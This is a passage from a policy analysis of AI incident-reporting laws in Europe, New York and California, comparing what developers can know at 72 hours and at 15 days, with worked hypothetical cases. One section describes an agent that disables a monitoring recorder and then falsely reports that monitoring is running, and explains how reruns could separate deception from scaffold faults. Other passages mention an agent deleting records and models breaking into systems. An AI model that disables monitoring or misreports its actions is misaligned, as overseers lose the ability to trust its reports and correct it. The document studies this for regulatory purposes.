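| Chain of events | Provisional, then firm | Provisional, then firm | Not yet knowable, then provisional |
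| Evidence held | Firm | Provisional, then firm | Provisional, then firm |
| Action taken | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Number affected | Provisional | Provisional, then firm for deletions | Not yet knowable |
| Root cause | Provisional, then firm | Not yet knowable, then provisional | Not yet knowable |
| Related near misses | Not yet knowable, then provisional | Not yet knowable, then provisional | Not yet knowable |
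| Proof that the fix works | Firm | Not yet knowable, then provisional | Not yet knowable |

The freezer case is the easiest. The release log gives the hour the fault began, and a comparison of the two types of server shows where the wrong digits come from. If the faulty servers handled 1.5 million requests, about 30,000 answers were wrong, although the developer can't tell which of them a customer relied on. Once engineers remove the new code, 149 clean answers are enough to show that the error rate has fallen below 2%, and they can collect those in minutes. They should collect them at both quiet and busy times, in case the fault depends on server load. The root cause is firm by day 15 only because there is one fault. If three had overlapped, as at Anthropic in August 2025, it would probably have stayed provisional.

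The developer can also easily explain why the freezer incident qualifies. The loss is serious harm to property under the European code, though it does not resemble a critical safety incident in New York or California. The clinic incident qualifies just as clearly under the European code because a patient is in hospital. The provisional rating applies to New York, where the developer has to decide whether the agent was out of control.

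Most of the time needed to find the root cause of the clinic incident goes into preparation. Testing all four combinations of old and new prompt and weights takes 1,200 runs, or about an hour at 100 runs at a time. But the developer first needs the deployer's old prompt and a working copy of its delete tool, which could easily take more than three days to arrange. After that, about 110 runs with each prompt would show that restoring the old one cut the failure rate from 9% to 1%. This finding would still be provisional at day 15 because it covers only one receptionist's request and one database.

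In the pharmacy's case, the extra 12 days help only with facts that other people can supply. Billing records can show which model the pharmacy used, and the son can describe what his mother read. The records might also show that the pharmacy sent 60,000 requests that week, but the developer can't tell how many were affected by a fault it hasn't identified. An engineer could ask the model about the same thing 300 times, but nobody knows how the mother worded her question, so even getting only correct answers would mean little. The developer would still owe a European report if the son's story made its model's involvement reasonably likely.

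### The causal question inside "why it qualifies"

For some incidents, a developer can't complete the New York or California report without knowing the cause. Unlike the European report, neither requires a root cause, but both require the reasons the incident qualifies, and those can depend on the cause.

The clearest example is deception. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one kind of critical safety incident occurs when a model turns "deceptive techniques" on its own developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". New York uses the same words. Suppose an AI agent working inside a developer's own company stops a program that records its commands. In its daily summary, the agent then writes that all monitoring is running. Staff can confirm within an hour that the summary is false, but there are several possible reasons for it:

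- The scaffold dropped the message showing that the recorder had stopped, so the model had no information about it.
- The model copied the sentence from the previous day's summary.
- The model produced the false sentence because it would keep staff from restarting the recorder.

Only the last of these clearly fits the legal test. To tell them apart, an engineer has to check whether the message was in the model's input, then restart the agent many times from just before the summary. The engineer would include the message in some restarts, leave it out of others, and in a third set tell the agent that nobody reads the summaries. If the agent writes the false sentence just as often when it could not mislead anyone, copying is the more likely explanation. The developer would have to do what amounts to a root cause analysis to fill in a field that appears to need only a sentence.

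Finding out why a model acted as it did can take far longer than 72 hours. Anthropic took 47 days to publish its tests of whether its models' stated beliefs explained their break-ins.

Neither state defines "deceptive techniques", but the European code's glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". That definition doesn't depend on a motive, but "systematically" suggests that one false summary is not enough, so a developer would need reruns to apply it. The American phrase "to subvert" could refer to the purpose of the deception or only to its effect. If it refers to purpose, a developer that investigates the false summary carefully will have to report it, while one that doesn't investigate may never have to. An authority that wants early reports should therefore prefer the reading based on effect.

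New York's standard is reasonable belief, so the developer doesn't have to prove deception before reporting. It could write: "The agent disabled a monitoring program and then stated that monitoring was running. We have not established why. We are reporting because deception is a reasonable explanation." It would still have to explain how the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a separate and perhaps harder judgement.

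The other triggers also require causation. A loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". Suppose deletions like the clinic's had seriously injured 60 patients in a single incident. The developer might argue that the search tool had mislabelled the records and the agent had merely deleted what it was given. Checking that argument would require the same tests of the prompt, tool and weights that the developer needs to find a root cause.

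Better definitions would help, but they may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the wording of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, it was still not settled which incidents were critical enough to report.

Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives avoids much of the problem by using observable triggers, including "behavior expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight". A transcript could be enough to show such behaviour, and the developer could leave the reason for it to the report's section on known or suspected causes.

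### The dispute over short deadlines

Illinois, which METR (2026) counts as the third state to regulate frontier developers, has adopted a 72-hour deadline like New York's. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance blog, warns that most frontier developers are not ready for it. European privacy law already gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach, but the blog argues that meeting such a deadline requires established ways to detect and classify incidents, which AI lacks.

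Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins is stronger evidence that haste leads to mistakes, although the company set that timetable itself. Acting quickly was still useful, because two of the three organisations first heard of the break-ins from Anthropic. The weakest part of the July account was its explanation of the models' behaviour. New York and California would have required that explanation only if the incident's legal category depended on it. This seems a better reason to keep early reports short than to delay them.

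The second objection, that reporting takes staff away from repairs, is unlikely to apply to an ordinary outage. In the four outages at Cloudflare, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI, engineers restored service within 15 hours, which would have left more than two days to write a report before the 72-hour deadline. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI was still finding models to shut down ten days after the first alert. A large company can give the report to people who are not working on the repair, but a small one may not be able to.

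Preparation would reduce the burden, but developers showed little public sign of it in 2025. The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none, though OpenAI said it had internal response plans and staff on call. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

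The legal texts address fear of liability more directly than the other objections. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, and California has the same rule and exemption.

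A developer that gave the wrong number of affected clinics would probably not break this rule, because the number is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The exemption is less certain to protect a developer that presented an untested theory as the cause of a catastrophic incident. Even if the developer believed the theory, a court could find it unreasonable to state it as fact.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum penalties for a large developer that fails to report as for one that makes a forbidden statement. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not failures to report, so a developer that delays for fear of making a mistake could face those penalties without that defence. New York is also preparing to enforce the law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026,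 according to EconoTimes.

Private lawsuits are a more realistic concern. IRMI, which publishes guidance for the insurance industry, points out that the RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations of the Act. But the patient at the clinic could still sue under ordinary law. Section 1422, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts incident reports from public-records requests but doesn't bar their use in court. In Europe, developers who sign the code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant may still be able to quote one.

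Moran's bill would go much further by barring courts from admitting a report, or material written solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it. A patient could still rely on facts obtained elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban false statements only in the reports that developers publish when they release a model, and only when developers know the statements are inaccurate. An honest error in an incident report would fall outside that ban.

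Supporters of short deadlines care most about early warning. The California legislature called timely reports "essential" for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and New York's legislature made a nearly identical finding. Both states also let developers amend a report after filing it.

The Canary Institute's blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes 72 hours as "probably a good call". It also argues that the Hugging Face attack was disclosed in the wrong order, because the victim described it five days before OpenAI did. According to an earlier post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that gave smaller developers 15 days and punished them only for knowingly false statements.

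A shorter deadline might not have changed that order, because OpenAI disclosed the attack within 72 hours, the day after linking it to its agents. A reporting law would have produced an earlier warning only if the reporting period had started with the signs that OpenAI's staff saw between May and early July. The event that starts the period can therefore matter more for early warning than the period's length.

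Critics of the companies also suspect that developers will use uncertainty as an excuse. The Canary post makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act, which requires very little content in a report and gives officials no power to demand more than "the developer volunteers". It contrasts the Act with aviation, where people who promptly report near misses usually escape discipline and a separate agency with legal powers investigates crashes. The post counts about 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database, none of them investigated by anyone with the power to ask follow-up questions.

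A developer in New York could report that the cause is unknown and never return to the subject, because under the law it "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. The European code requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and Moran's bill would require them as new information arrives. The ratings in the first table support a 72-hour deadline for the date, the model, the description and the action taken. For the other fields, a duty to update would probably achieve more than a longer first deadline.

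### Labels, unknowns and saved logs

Developers can make early reports more useful by attaching a confidence label to each statement. "Confirmed" could mean that a record shows it, "likely" that a test supports it, and "suspected" that nobody has tested it. On 12 March, the clinic's developer might write:

"We have confirmed that the agent deleted 1,900 records after the delete tool rejected its first request, and that in February the deployer removed a line about confirming large deletions. We suspect that removing the line made the deletion more likely, but we have not yet tested this."

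With the label, the developer can put something useful in the root cause field at 72 hours, and the field's rating changes from not yet knowable to provisional. Another deployer that had removed a similar line could restore it that day if the authority or the developer passed on the warning. But the label adds no evidence, and a company could use it to spread a convenient theory, such as "suspected user error", so each suspicion should come with the fact that supports it and the test that could disprove it.

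A report also needs to explain why something is unknown. Samwald and colleagues require developers to record any listed information they don't yet have, but an entry that reads only "not yet known" could mean that nobody has looked, that a test was inconclusive or that the evidence no longer exists. For the pharmacy, an honest entry under root cause would be: "Not known. Neither company kept the conversation, so we do not expect to find out." For the clinic, it might be: "Not known. We will test both prompts by 19 March." If that date passes without a result, the authority can ask about those tests. New York and California have no separate field for unknowns, but a developer can include them in the plain description.

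Saved logs help more than either of these because they change what the developer can find out. The next table shows the pharmacy's case at 15 days, first with careful labels and then as it would have been if the pharmacy had kept its transcripts.

| Field | No logs, with labels | Transcripts saved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Suspected: the son's recollection | Firm |
| Plain description | Suspected: the son's account of the answer | Firm |
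| Chain of events | Suspected: no record of the conversation | Firm up to the chatbot's answer |
| Number affected | Not known: the fault is unidentified | Provisional: staff can search for both medicines |
| Root cause | Not known, and unlikely to become known | Provisional: engineers can replay the conversation |
| Related near misses | Suspected: any similar complaints | Provisional: staff can review similar answers |
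| Proof that the fix works | Not known: no failure rate to compare | Provisional: engineers can compare reruns |

Because developers can't gather this information only after an incident, the European code requires signatories to set up ways of tracking it beforehand. They must also keep what they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. But the code doesn't require a pharmacy to store its customers' conversations, so a developer could follow it and still have no transcript of this conversation. Even with a complete transcript, the developer could only report the harm provisionally. The transcript could show that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but the mother's doctors would have to establish whether the two medicines had made her ill.
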